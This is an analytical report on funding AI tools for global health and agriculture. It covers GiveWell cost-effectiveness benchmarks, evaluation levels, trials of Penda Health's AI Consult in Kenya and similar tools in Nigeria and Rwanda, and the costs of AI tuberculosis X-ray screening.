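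GiveWell then compares every programme with a benchmark of about 0.003 units per dollar. GiveWell (2026) calculates this from the cost of doubling the consumption of someone who lives on $2.15 a day, adjusted for local prices, which is about $333 per person per year in actual money. Since May 2026, GiveWell has looked for programmes that achieve at least six times the benchmark, or 0.018 units per dollar. A programme whose only benefit was preventing the deaths of young children could spend about $7,000 per death prevented and still qualify.

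The benchmark used to be the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor households money without conditions. New research led GiveWell to conclude that this programme does three to four times as much good as previously thought. An AI tool that reaches twice the benchmark would therefore do less good than giving the money to poor households through GiveDirectly.

Bed nets do much better. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a $276 million grant, shared with Coefficient Giving, for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects it to prevent about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each. That figure already accounts for GiveWell's view that half of the nets would have reached people anyway. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — Support for ITN Campaigns* put an earlier net grant at 9 to 19 times the benchmark, depending on the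 place. GiveWell calls all such numbers "extremely rough", so a gap between five and six times the benchmark means little, though a gap between one and ten is harder to dismiss.

Other funders' choices also show what the alternatives are worth. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, Mousa's employer, raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. The Gates Foundation has promised about as much for AI over two years. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that Coefficient Giving expects its main backer and others to give much more to global health in future. It wants to fund good programmes now, while few donors compete for them, and to help charities grow enough to use the later money. It also finds GiveWell an easy way to give large sums quickly, because delivering vaccines or nets is simpler to expand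 than research or advocacy.

Coefficient Giving's decision was not a choice of nets over AI tools, but it suggests that proven programmes can still use a great deal of money and that an AI funder cannot assume somebody else has already paid for them. GiveWell aims to grant at least $2.5 billion for malaria alone between 2027 and 2032, according to its *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*.

The extra money also lowers the standard an AI grant has to meet. Earlier in 2026, GiveWell cut its minimum from eight times its benchmark to six. It expects the change to allow about $90 million of grants it might not otherwise have made (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Coefficient Giving halved the minimum for its global health grants, to about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, or $100 for each year of healthy life. The minimum could rise again, because Coefficient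 Giving calls its increase in giving a "one-off surge" and says the money it expects depends on very volatile assets.

### Four levels of evidence, from answers to harvests

An applicant with an AI tool can usually produce impressive numbers, but those numbers may measure the wrong thing. The Agency Fund, which supports nonprofits that build AI products, worked with the Center for Global Development and J-PAL on a way to sort them. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, separates four levels: the model's output, whether people use the product, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether their lives improve.

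FarmerChat, an advice service from the nonprofit Digital Green, has results for the first three. It answers questions by voice, text and image for about 1.6 million farmers in six countries. The figures come from the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote.

Developers test a model by writing realistic questions with ideal answers and scoring its responses against them. In one test of crop advice, FarmerChat's model retrieved 26% of the correct responses before extra training and just over 50% afterwards, so it may still have missed nearly half. A short test can also miss dangerous answers if they are rare. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) sets a minimum of 30 to 50 test items. If one answer in 100 were dangerous, a test of 50 questions would have a 60% chance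 of finding none.

The next level measures use, because good answers don't help farmers who never see them. After Digital Green dropped a long registration form, completed sign-ups rose by 21%. When a phone company waived data charges, farmers sent 31% more queries. But heavy use can be misleading. Farmers who opened FarmerChat's visual stories stayed longer, and the developers could not tell whether they were interested or confused. Total use also doesn't show which groups are missing. Women make up only 35% of users, and interviews suggest that many others do not trust the service.

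Digital Green surveyed users in Kenya to learn whether advice changes behaviour, and about seven in ten said they had taken practical action on their farms. Farmers who had given up on the service may not have answered, and those who did answer may have exaggerated, as some farmers in the lime trials apparently did. The playbook therefore calls for at least one check from outside the product, such as a shop's sales records. Farmers who did follow the advice may still have lost money by it.

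Only the last level, a comparison with similar farmers who did not get the service, can show whether the service raised harvests or incomes. Digital Green is running randomised trials with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University of Bordeaux, but the results are not yet available. Even in a randomised trial, an average can hide losses among the weakest users, and a finding of no effect does not by itself show which earlier step failed. Unless someone records the costs, a funder cannot judge whether a good result justifies paying for more.

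The Agency Fund (2025) warns that trials of final outcomes often cost millions of dollars and suggests waiting until earlier results are strong and the developer is preparing to expand. Abrol and colleagues also ask funders not to demand such trials too early. This is sensible for a product that changes every week, but it means the funder won't know the effect on people's lives for a year or more.

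Few developers work through the levels in order. *How AI evaluation works in practice* (Fuletra and You, 2026) found that they start with whatever worries them most. RightWalk Foundation, which built an AI agent for a government apprenticeship website, first checked whether people would use it at all. Starting there seems reasonable when a wrong answer wastes a few hours, but if a wrong answer could kill someone, the funder should insist on safety tests before any patient tries the tool.

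### Three kinds of bet

How much evidence a funder can fairly ask for depends on what the applicant is attempting. The Center for Global Development distinguishes between improving proven programmes, working on known problems that lack solutions, and open exploration.

An AI tutor that imitates one-to-one maths lessons belongs with the proven programmes, because researchers have already shown that personal tutoring works. The applicant should be able to provide those studies, the cost per pupil with and without AI, and evidence that pupils use the tutor in the way that made human tutoring work. The Center for Global Development thinks another trial will usually be needed, since adding AI may change the programme. That trial should compare the AI tutor with a human one where possible. The AI tutor could still be the better purchase if pupils learn somewhat less from it but it costs a tenth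 as much.

Developing new vaccines, breeding drought-resistant crops and improving tax collection are known problems without reliable solutions. An applicant working on one of them cannot point to an earlier success, but can explain why earlier attempts failed and what AI would change. The funder can pay for a small test that might prove the explanation wrong, such as planting crop varieties selected using an AI model beside those a breeder would have chosen. It can hold back the rest of the money until the results are in.

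It is unclear whether digital farm advice counts as a proven programme. A Center for Global Development article lists digital extension among the proven programmes that AI could improve, but also says that neither extension nor its AI versions have reliably raised productivity. The small, uncertain gains from phone advice fit the second statement better. FarmerChat therefore needs its own evidence on harvests, because results from older services offer it little support.

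Open exploration means paying people to look for uses of AI that nobody has thought of, for instance by placing entrepreneurs in clinics and schools. Asking them for a cost per life saved would encourage them to make up a number. A funder can ask what they have built before, how many ideas they will try, what would make them drop one, and whether they will publish the failures. It should judge the whole set of projects, since one success may make up for many failures. The Center for Global Development suspects that the riskier bets offer higher returns, but admits that nobody will know until funders have tried them.

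GiveWell makes some grants mainly to learn things that would improve later decisions. According to its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact*, it made 18 such grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, or around 9% of what it committed that year. One went to GiveDirectly to try new versions of its cash programme. *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) estimates that the pilots alone would achieve four to six times the benchmark, which is at or below GiveWell's minimum, and justifies the grant mainly by the chance of expanding a better programme later. The same argument can support an AI pilot, provided somebody is likely to pay for the expansion.

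### A worked calculation for a clinic tool

Suppose a charity wants to build a tool that advises nurses treating sick children under five in a low-income country. The figures in the table are invented, except the value of preventing a death, which comes from GiveWell.

| Input | Figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Children treated over three years | 600,000 | |
| Cost of building and testing | $600,000 | $1 per child |
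| Running costs | $1 per child | $2 per child, $1.2 million in total |
| Deaths without the tool | 5 per 1,000 children | 3,000 deaths |
| Effect if the tool works | 5% fewer deaths | 150 deaths prevented |
| Value of preventing each death | 127 units | 19,050 units |
| Chance that the tool fails | 50% | 9,525 units |
| Share due to the grant | 60% | 5,715 units |

The grant would produce 5,715 units for $1.2 million, or about 0.0048 units per dollar, which is 1.6 times GiveWell's benchmark. That is well below GiveWell's minimum of six times the benchmark and below GiveDirectly's cash transfers. The funder can expect to prevent 45 deaths at about $27,000 each, more than six times the cost of preventing a death with bed nets in the Congo.

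The charity could make the same tool look far better without saying anything false. If it counted only the building costs and assumed that the tool would work and that nobody else would supply one, the result would be 10.6 times the benchmark, as good as many net programmes. Including running costs, with the same assumptions, would cut that to 5.3 times.

A full estimate would also count the illness the tool prevents and the higher earnings of children who stay healthy, but these benefits would have to nearly quadruple the total for it to reach six. The funder can also improve the result by paying in stages. If it could recognise a failed tool after one year and stop paying the running costs, the expected cost would fall to $1 million and the result would rise to 1.9.

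The next table changes one figure at a time, again using invented ranges except for the values of a life.

| Input | Low case | High case | Multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in deaths if the tool works | 1% | 15% | 0.3 to 4.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 children without the tool | 2 | 10 | 0.6 to 3.2 |
| Running costs per child | $3 | $0.20 | 0.8 to 2.6 |
| Chance that the tool works | 25% | 75% | 0.8 to 2.4 |
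| Share due to the grant | 30% | 90% | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Value of preventing a death | 84 (newborn) | 134 (aged five to nine) | 1.1 to 1.7 |

The tool's effect on deaths is the largest source of uncertainty in the result. Doubling it changes the result no more than doubling the number of deaths without the tool, but its plausible range is wider because the funder knows much less about it. Tests of the model's answers cannot measure this effect. A tool that scores 95% on written cases might prevent 15% of deaths or none, depending on whether nurses follow its advice and the clinic has the drugs.

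No single change raises the result to six times the benchmark, but several together can. If the tool served six million children at a running cost of 20 cents each, it would achieve 10.6 times the benchmark, but at $1 each it would achieve only 2.9 times. The low cost of copying software is probably the best argument for AI grants, but it holds only if support, training and connectivity get cheaper too.

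A funder can compare farm tools against the same benchmark. To reach six times the benchmark, a tool for farmers living on about $2.15 a day would have to raise their consumption by roughly $4 to $6 for every dollar spent, depending on how much more the first extra dollars are worth than later ones. The hypothetical voice service discussed earlier, which returned $1.67 per dollar, would fall well short. The real text messages about lime returned about $8 per dollar before management costs, so a very cheap service with a very large audience might reach that level.

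### When trial results go out of date

A trial is the obvious way to measure an AI tool's effect on people's lives, but many developers object that AI changes too fast. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* reports that 741 registered studies involving AI were due to last 11.3 months on average, long enough for the leading companies to release more than three generations of models. Publication takes even longer, and by then the model tested may no longer be on sale. A funder who rejects the tool because of an old result may therefore be judging a version that no longer exists.

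IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* accepts that trials are slow but argues for timing them better instead of abandoning them. IDinsight, a research organisation that works with governments and charities, would wait until the product is stable, run one trial comparing people who have it with people who don't, and then test each new version against the previous one.

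A stronger reply is that much of what a trial measures has little to do with the model. Peruvian teachers barely changed their lessons after years with laptops, and a better chatbot will not fix a shortage of fertiliser in village shops. The Center for Global Development suggests that the skill of the team delivering a tool may matter more than the choice of tool. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) notes that AI runs into habits, incentives and constraints that developers find hard to predict.

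How long a trial's results stay useful depends on why the tool succeeded or failed. If nurses ignored correct advice, or followed it but had no drugs to give, a newer model will probably fail as well. If the advice was wrong, the result may be useless within a year. A funder can tell these cases apart only if the trial recorded the tool's answers, how much it was used and what users did in response, as well as the final outcome. Funders should therefore pay only for trials that record all four.

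The reply is weaker for the comparison group, whose access to AI can change within months. Farmers who were supposed to go without advice may start asking a free chatbot, and the trial then measures the difference between two AI tools. A grant can therefore add less even if the tool it funds helps each user more, because farmers could get some of that help without the grant.

Researchers can keep a trial's results useful for longer by recording which version of the AI each person used and keeping some users on the original. The Center for Global Development also proposes adding a group that gets a cheaper model, or one that runs on most phones, since a government is more likely to afford that version. Some trials can also be quicker. An eight-week trial in Sierra Leone found a large gain in maths among more than 1,700 pupils using an AI tutor, though trials that measure harvests or deaths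 will always take longer.

Between trials, developers can randomly assign users to one of two versions of an AI tool and compare an early sign of success, such as whether patients finish their medicine. They first need evidence that this sign predicts the final outcome, which usually only a trial can provide. Adding each small improvement to the original trial's result also assumes that nothing else has changed, which becomes harder to believe every year.

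IDinsight would run a new trial when the setting, the product or the way people use it has changed enough to make the old result doubtful. For example, a service like FarmerChat might move to a country with different crops, or most farmers nearby might now have a good free chatbot. The service might add loans to its advice, or switch from text to spoken conversation and so reach people who cannot read. Users may also lose interest once the novelty fades, or start following advice they used to check. A new model alone does not justify another trial if it passes the same tests and people keep using the service in the same way. The funder and the charity can write these conditions for a new trial into the grant agreement, before either has a result to defend.

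The spending that a trial could redirect also has to be large enough to justify the trial's cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trial costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of showing that a tool only matches the benchmark, in which case the funder would move its money to programmes that do six times as much good per dollar. If the funder plans to spend $20 million on the tool, the trial adds as much good on average as $20 million spent at the benchmark, compared with $6 million if the trial's budget went to those programmes instead. If it plans to spend only $2 million, the trial adds only $2 million on the same measure, and the funder should settle for cheaper evidence or fund something else.

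## Language models that advise clinic staff

Language models do well on medical exams, and donors and technology companies want clinic staff in poor countries to use them. These staff often have no doctor to ask. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Many patients reach a clinic and still don't get the right care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) notes that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had sought care.

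Clinical decision support is software that advises a health worker during or after a consultation. Two large studies have evaluated AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya.

### How AI Consult works

Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, and its patients pay in cash or through insurance. Most see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. The officer types notes into an electronic record during the visit. Each time the officer finishes one of five parts (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs), AI Consult sends everything written so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. AI Consult also sends instructions that summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines, describe Penda's clinics and give examples of serious and minor mistakes.

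The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, usually within about three seconds. Green means it found no problem. Yellow shows a small bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave the decision unchanged. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the sound on any other day.

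The model's advice is based only on what the officer has typed. It can flag that nobody recorded a child's temperature, but it cannot take into account that the child looks very ill unless the officer enters that too.

Penda needed several attempts to make the tool useful. In the first version, officers had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried having the tool check the notes as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also gave red alerts for so many missing details that officers might have begun to ignore them all.

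Penda was unusually well prepared. It had used electronic records since 2017, and in 2019 it began adding fixed, non-AI reminders for common conditions. Within a year of introducing the reminders and other improvements, its staff followed national guidelines over 90% of the time, compared with a national baseline of 40%. A clinic that still uses paper might therefore gain more from electronic records and simple reminders than from a language model. An applicant who wants to put AI into such a clinic should explain why the simpler system would not be enough.

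### The 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to 57 officers who had the tool with visits to 49 who did not. It reports 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups in its tables add up to 39,579.

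To count errors, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know which officers had used AI. They scored each visit from one to five on the patient's history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment. A score of one or two counted as an error. The table shows how much less often officers with the tool made errors.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in next seven weeks |
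|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first month's reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could easily be due to chance. After that, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Korom and colleagues calculate that it would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000 if all of Penda's officers used it.

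These figures also imply that the reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The reviewers could mark down a treatment plan for leaving out advice to the patient as well as for choosing the wrong drug, so many of the errors would probably have done no harm.

The reviewers also saw only the written record. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. A doctor may give a higher score after reading a fuller note, even if the patient received the same care. Two doctors reviewing the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

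Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda's safety reports recorded one death in each group. AI Consult had produced red alerts in both cases, but the officer in the comparison group could not see them. In the AI group, the alerts recommended oxygen for an infant, but Penda could not tell whether the officer had seen them because the pop-ups did not yet work reliably. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

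Getting officers to act on the alerts took a lot of work. In the first weeks, officers with the tool ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same as officers who could not see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others, told each officer how they compared with their peers, and asked everyone to write notes during the visit instead of afterwards. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it. Penda had also made the software faster and rewritten its instructions, so the coaching may not explain the whole drop. Still, a donor who pays only for software would probably get results closer to those of the first weeks.

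OpenAI had an interest in a good result. It paid for the study, selected the reviewing doctors and took part in the analysis, and 17 of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. It had also given Penda computing credits and technical help. The paper openly reports that patients did not clearly benefit. Hiding the groups from the reviewers was a real safeguard, but it could not prevent the tool from improving the notes more than the care.

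### What happened to patients in the later trial

A second study began in the same clinics on 22 April 2025, four days after the first one ended. Agweyu and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, but neither it nor OpenAI had a role in the design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and this time lost touch with only about 1%. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

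Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment matters because one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the comparison group's. The result was not statistically significant. The central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the result is consistent with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

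Five fewer failures would be a useful improvement on a base of about 20 per 1,000. The trial could not reliably detect a change that small, because the researchers had designed it to detect a 50% fall. Only six patients died and 27 were admitted to hospital. Two outside academics calculated that detecting modest effects on such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

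The tool again improved the records. Reviewers of 2,000 visits gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of officers who had AI. The World Bank credits the tool with better adherence to guidelines, including those on drug choice and dosage. But the trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or in how they treated high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients, so they could easily have missed an improvement.

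The officers often failed to act on good advice. A panel of doctors checked 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed only about a fifth of the alerts, and the panel thought their response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Officers received no extra incentives to use the tool during this trial.

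The trial may also understate what AI Consult can do. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used the tool during the earlier rollout, and Korom and colleagues found that officers with the tool gradually learned to avoid mistakes before it alerted them. Penda's care was already better than usual, which left less to improve. A rural public clinic has more to gain, but it may lack the computers, drugs and managers that helped Penda use the tool.

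Using the model cost only four cents a patient. The AI group spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, according to an analysis added after the trial. The saving is encouraging, but the four-cent figure excludes the cost of building the software, training staff and maintaining the records system.

### Nigeria and Rwanda

Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler tool in Nigeria. In *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, they examined whether a model could give useful feedback "out of the box". Many health workers in poor countries keep few records, so a tool that needs years of preparation would not reach them. The researchers worked at two outpatient clinics with community health extension workers, who have about three years of training.

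The health workers liked the model's advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of their patients, according to the study's entry in the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials. Academic doctors who later read some of the notes preferred the plans made with AI. But doctors at the clinics saw little or no improvement in the diagnoses or treatment.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laboratory results were mixed too. With AI, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of the conditions tested for.

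The disagreement between the two groups of doctors is a reason for caution about the first Kenyan study, which also relied on doctors reading notes. Language models are very good at making a plan look complete, and a reader who never meets the patient cannot tell whether the plan suits that patient. Funders should give much less weight to ratings of written records than to a second examination, a laboratory test or what later happened to the patient.

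The World Bank's *AI's Social Impact* (2026) adds that the model in Nigeria did not reliably spot diagnoses the health workers had missed, and that the workers were poor at telling good advice from bad. The weaker business owners in the Kenyan trial of a ChatGPT adviser seem to have had the same difficulty.

Recording consultations can make a language model less dependent on a health worker's notes. A study in Rwanda recorded consultations in the background to test whether language models could identify which patients needed referral. The World Bank reports that nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete. Better microphones might fix some of this, but busy clinics are noisy, and a developer who tests the tool only on clean recordings will not discover the problem.

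### The World Bank's doubts and the case for Horizon1000

The World Bank calls language models in frontline health care "not yet a priority". It cites the mixed results from Kenya and Nigeria, the recordings in Rwanda, and the models' lack of information about which diseases are common in a particular place and season. It is more favourable to AI that reads X-rays and eye scans.

Evidence of any kind is scarce. The bank cites a review by Sautmann and Weinert, who used an OpenAI model to help screen more than 280,000 papers in March 2026. Nearly 10,000 of them concerned AI in health. Only 57 studies tested a tool for frontline care with its intended users and real patients' data in a poor country or another place with few resources. Of those, 17 measured the tool's effect on patients' health, on the quantity or quality of care, or on its cost. The automated search may have missed some studies,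 but even twice as many would give a health minister very little evidence. Sautmann also worked on the Nigerian study, so the bank's sources are not entirely independent.

The bank also warns that assistants based on language models are expensive to run at scale and that firms now sell them below cost to win customers. The warning about expense looks overstated for a tool like AI Consult. If OpenAI raised its prices tenfold, the model would still cost only 40 cents a patient, though that would matter in a public clinic with a very small budget.

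Supporters of a faster start have reasonable arguments. In July 2026 Bill Gates argued that bringing AI to Africa only after rich countries have benefited from it would deepen health inequalities (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026). Korom and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff, argue that the main obstacle is now fitting the models into clinics, rather than the models' quality. Penda's experience supports this claim. If they are right, waiting for better models would achieve little, and the work in clinics needs funding.

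The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a $50 million programme, in January 2026. It aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. The tools are meant to help staff diagnose patients, use scarce resources and make other decisions. The budget comes to $50,000 a clinic. A clinic as busy as Penda's average would have about 25,000 visits a year and spend about $1,000 on a model that costs four cents a patient. Most of the money could therefore go to equipment, connections, records and training.

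There is little public information about the programme's progress. In July 2026, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) described Horizon1000 as starting with a pilot in Rwanda and repeated the target for 2028, but gave no number of clinics reached or results for patients. allAfrica's *Bill Gates in Rwanda to Explore Health, AI Progress* (2026) reports that Gates visited the country that month and praised its government for getting new technology to the people who need it. That record makes Rwanda a sensible place to start, but a programme that succeeds there might not succeed under a less capable health ministry.

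The World Bank and Gates disagree less than it seems. The bank is advising governments, which must weigh these tools against other uses of a tight budget. A foundation can fund tests of tools that a ministry should not yet buy. The evidence supports starting trials in Africa now, as Gates wants, but it does not yet support putting the tools in 1,000 clinics without a way to measure patient outcomes.

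### Who should pay for trials and for rollout

The strongest case for foundation funding is for trials. Every ministry and clinic chain can use published results, so no single clinic has enough reason to pay for a trial of 100,000 patients. AI firms have the money and a commercial reason to pay, but they gain from a favourable result. They should contribute cash and free use of their models, while independent researchers design the trial, analyse the data and decide what to publish. OpenAI had no role in any of these three tasks in the second Kenyan trial.

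Horizon1000 could provide the large trial that Penda could not. If it reaches clinics over several years, the organisers could draw lots to decide which get the tool first and compare them with those still waiting. Following 200 patients at each of 1,000 clinics would give a sample of 200,000. The analysis would need to account for how patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, and phoning patients would add to the cost. But the clinics would be getting the tool anyway, so the trial would cost much less than a separate programme. One group should get electronic records and fixed reminders without AI, to show whether the language model adds anything.

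Private chains should usually pay their own running costs. The model costs Penda four cents a patient, which it can afford, and insurers, who cover more than half of the visits, may save money on antibiotics. But clinics do not reliably gain from providing good care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. A clinic that stops giving out unnecessary antibiotics may therefore lose customers and pharmacy sales. This could justify a grant to test and adapt a tool, but it is a poor reason to pay a chain's software bill for years.

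A grant for adapting a tool is easier to defend if other clinics can reuse the work. Penda has published the full instructions it gives the model, and another clinic could copy and change them. But the records software belongs to a private supplier, so that clinic would still need some costly engineering. AI Consult can switch to another company's model, and funders should insist that other tools can too. The World Bank warns that suppliers use free pilots and exclusive contracts to make switching expensive.

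In public clinics, the health ministry is the natural long-term funder, since it already pays for staff and drugs. It should not have to commit money before a trial shows a benefit. A foundation could cover the first few years if the ministry agrees in advance which results would lead it to take over the funding and how much it could afford per patient.

A rough calculation shows why the full cost matters. Six of the 9,691 patients in the second Kenyan trial died, or about one in 1,600. If, for illustration, a tool prevented a tenth of such deaths, it would prevent one for every 16,000 patients. Each death prevented would cost about $650 if the only expense were the model, at four cents a patient, but about $16,000 if training, support and connections brought the total to $1 a patient. Under GiveWell's minimum standard, preventing the death of a young child can cost up to about $7,000, so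 a tool with no other benefit could cost at most 43 cents a patient.

Spending more could be worthwhile at clinics that treat sicker patients, and fewer hospital stays would add to the benefit. But nobody has shown that any of these tools prevents even one death in ten. Until a trial shows this, a foundation should pay for rollout only at the clinics needed for the trial, and agree with the ministry to stop if patients at those clinics do no better than patients at clinics with ordinary reminders.

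## AI that reads medical images and tests

Software that reads X-rays and eye photographs has more support from the World Bank than language models in clinics. Researchers can check its results against a laboratory test or an expert's reading. The need is also great, because low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people, compared with a world average of 44. Firms already sell many of these products, so a funder has to work out what still needs funding.

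### How software scores a chest X-ray

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs. Drugs can cure it, but health services missed or failed to report about 2.7 million of the 10.8 million people who fell ill in 2023, according to *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025). Many people with the disease have no symptoms, but an X-ray may show damage to their lungs. A sputum test, which looks for the bacterium's DNA in coughed-up phlegm, can then confirm the diagnosis.

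Developers train the software on X-rays from people with and without tuberculosis. It gives each new X-ray a score, usually from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. The screening programme chooses a threshold, and anyone who scores above it should get a sputum test. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on a screening effort in Uganda in which qXR, a product of the Indian firm Qure.ai, scored the X-rays of 52,835 people. Fewer than a quarter of those who scored 0.9 or more and took a sputum test had tuberculosis, so the score is not a probability of having the disease.

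At a low threshold, the software catches more sick people but also sends more healthy people for tests. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. At the developer's recommended threshold of 0.5, Sung and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8%. At 0.1, sensitivity rose to 89.9% and specificity fell to 83.6%. The table applies these figures to 1,000 people, 10 of whom have tuberculosis, on the assumption that the sputum test is always right.

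| Who gets a sputum test | Tests | Sick people found | Sick people missed | Healthy people tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 990 |
| Score of 0.1 or more | 171 | 9 | 1 | 162 |
| Score of 0.5 or more | 59 | 8 | 2 | 51 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 finds one more sick person but requires 112 more tests. Supplies cost about $12 a test in a Nigerian programme studied by Garg, John and colleagues (2025) in *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence*. At that price, finding the extra person costs about $1,300, excluding staff time.

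About 83% of people in the Ugandan study scored below 0.1 and were never asked for sputum, so Sung and colleagues based their estimates on a guess that one in 1,000 of these people had tuberculosis. If the true figure were three in 1,000, the estimated national rate, a threshold of 0.1 would catch only 75% of cases, because even a low rate of disease in such a large group means many missed patients.

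### What screening costs

Garg and colleagues studied 66 screening camps in north-east Nigeria in 2022, aimed mainly at nomadic communities. Staff asked 5,297 people about coughs, fever, night sweats and weight loss, and X-rayed them with a battery-powered machine. Sputum tests found 85 people with tuberculosis. The researchers then calculated what the camps would have found and spent under each of five rules.

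| Who gets a sputum test | Tests | Cases found | Total cost | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who have coughed for two weeks | 394 | 34 | $40,740 | $1,198 |
| People with any symptom | 906 | 77 | $48,939 | $636 |
| AI score of 0.5 or more | 424 | 76 | $56,589 | $745 |
| AI score of 0.3 or more | 738 | 81 | $61,424 | $758 |
| AI score of 0.3 or more, or any symptom | 1,021 | 85 | $65,704 | $773 |

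Garg and colleagues recommend that tuberculosis programmes explore AI, which clearly beats the traditional rule of screening for a long cough. But screening for any symptom found 77 of the 85 cases at the lowest cost per case. Adding X-rays and AI found the other eight, at about $2,100 each. With a threshold of 0.5, AI needed fewer than half as many tests as the any-symptom rule, but the X-rays cost more than this saved.

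The symptom rule may look better here than it should. Staff tested only 906 of the 3,083 people with symptoms, largely because many could not produce a good sample. Testing the rest would have cost more but might also have found more cases. X-rays are also most useful where many sick people have no symptoms. Only about 10% of the cases found with a score of 0.3 or more had no symptoms, and Garg and colleagues estimate that AI would cost the same per case as the any-symptom rule if that share were about 30%. The share was 36% in Nigeria's national survey. It was 79% in a rural South African district, according to *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*.

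The cost per person also depends on how many people the machine screens each day. The Nigerian X-ray machine cost $75,000, or about $60 per working day if it lasts five years. The programme screened an average of 37 people per working day, so the machine cost about $1.60 a person. In Manila, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières screens about 100 people a day (Min, Halton and colleagues, *Scanned*, 2025). At that rate, the same machine would cost about 60 cents a person.

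The World Bank contrasts the Nigerian study with an Indian government assessment in Maharashtra, which found qXR cheaper and more accurate than radiologists. The Indian clinics already took X-rays, so the software only had to replace the person reading them. The bank concludes that AI screening is most attractive on cost where X-rays are already in use. But it also expects AI to allow much broader screening, because programmes no longer have to find radiologists, and it values the chance to find people without symptoms. A funder could therefore start with software for existing X-ray machines and pay for new machines where surveys show many hidden cases.

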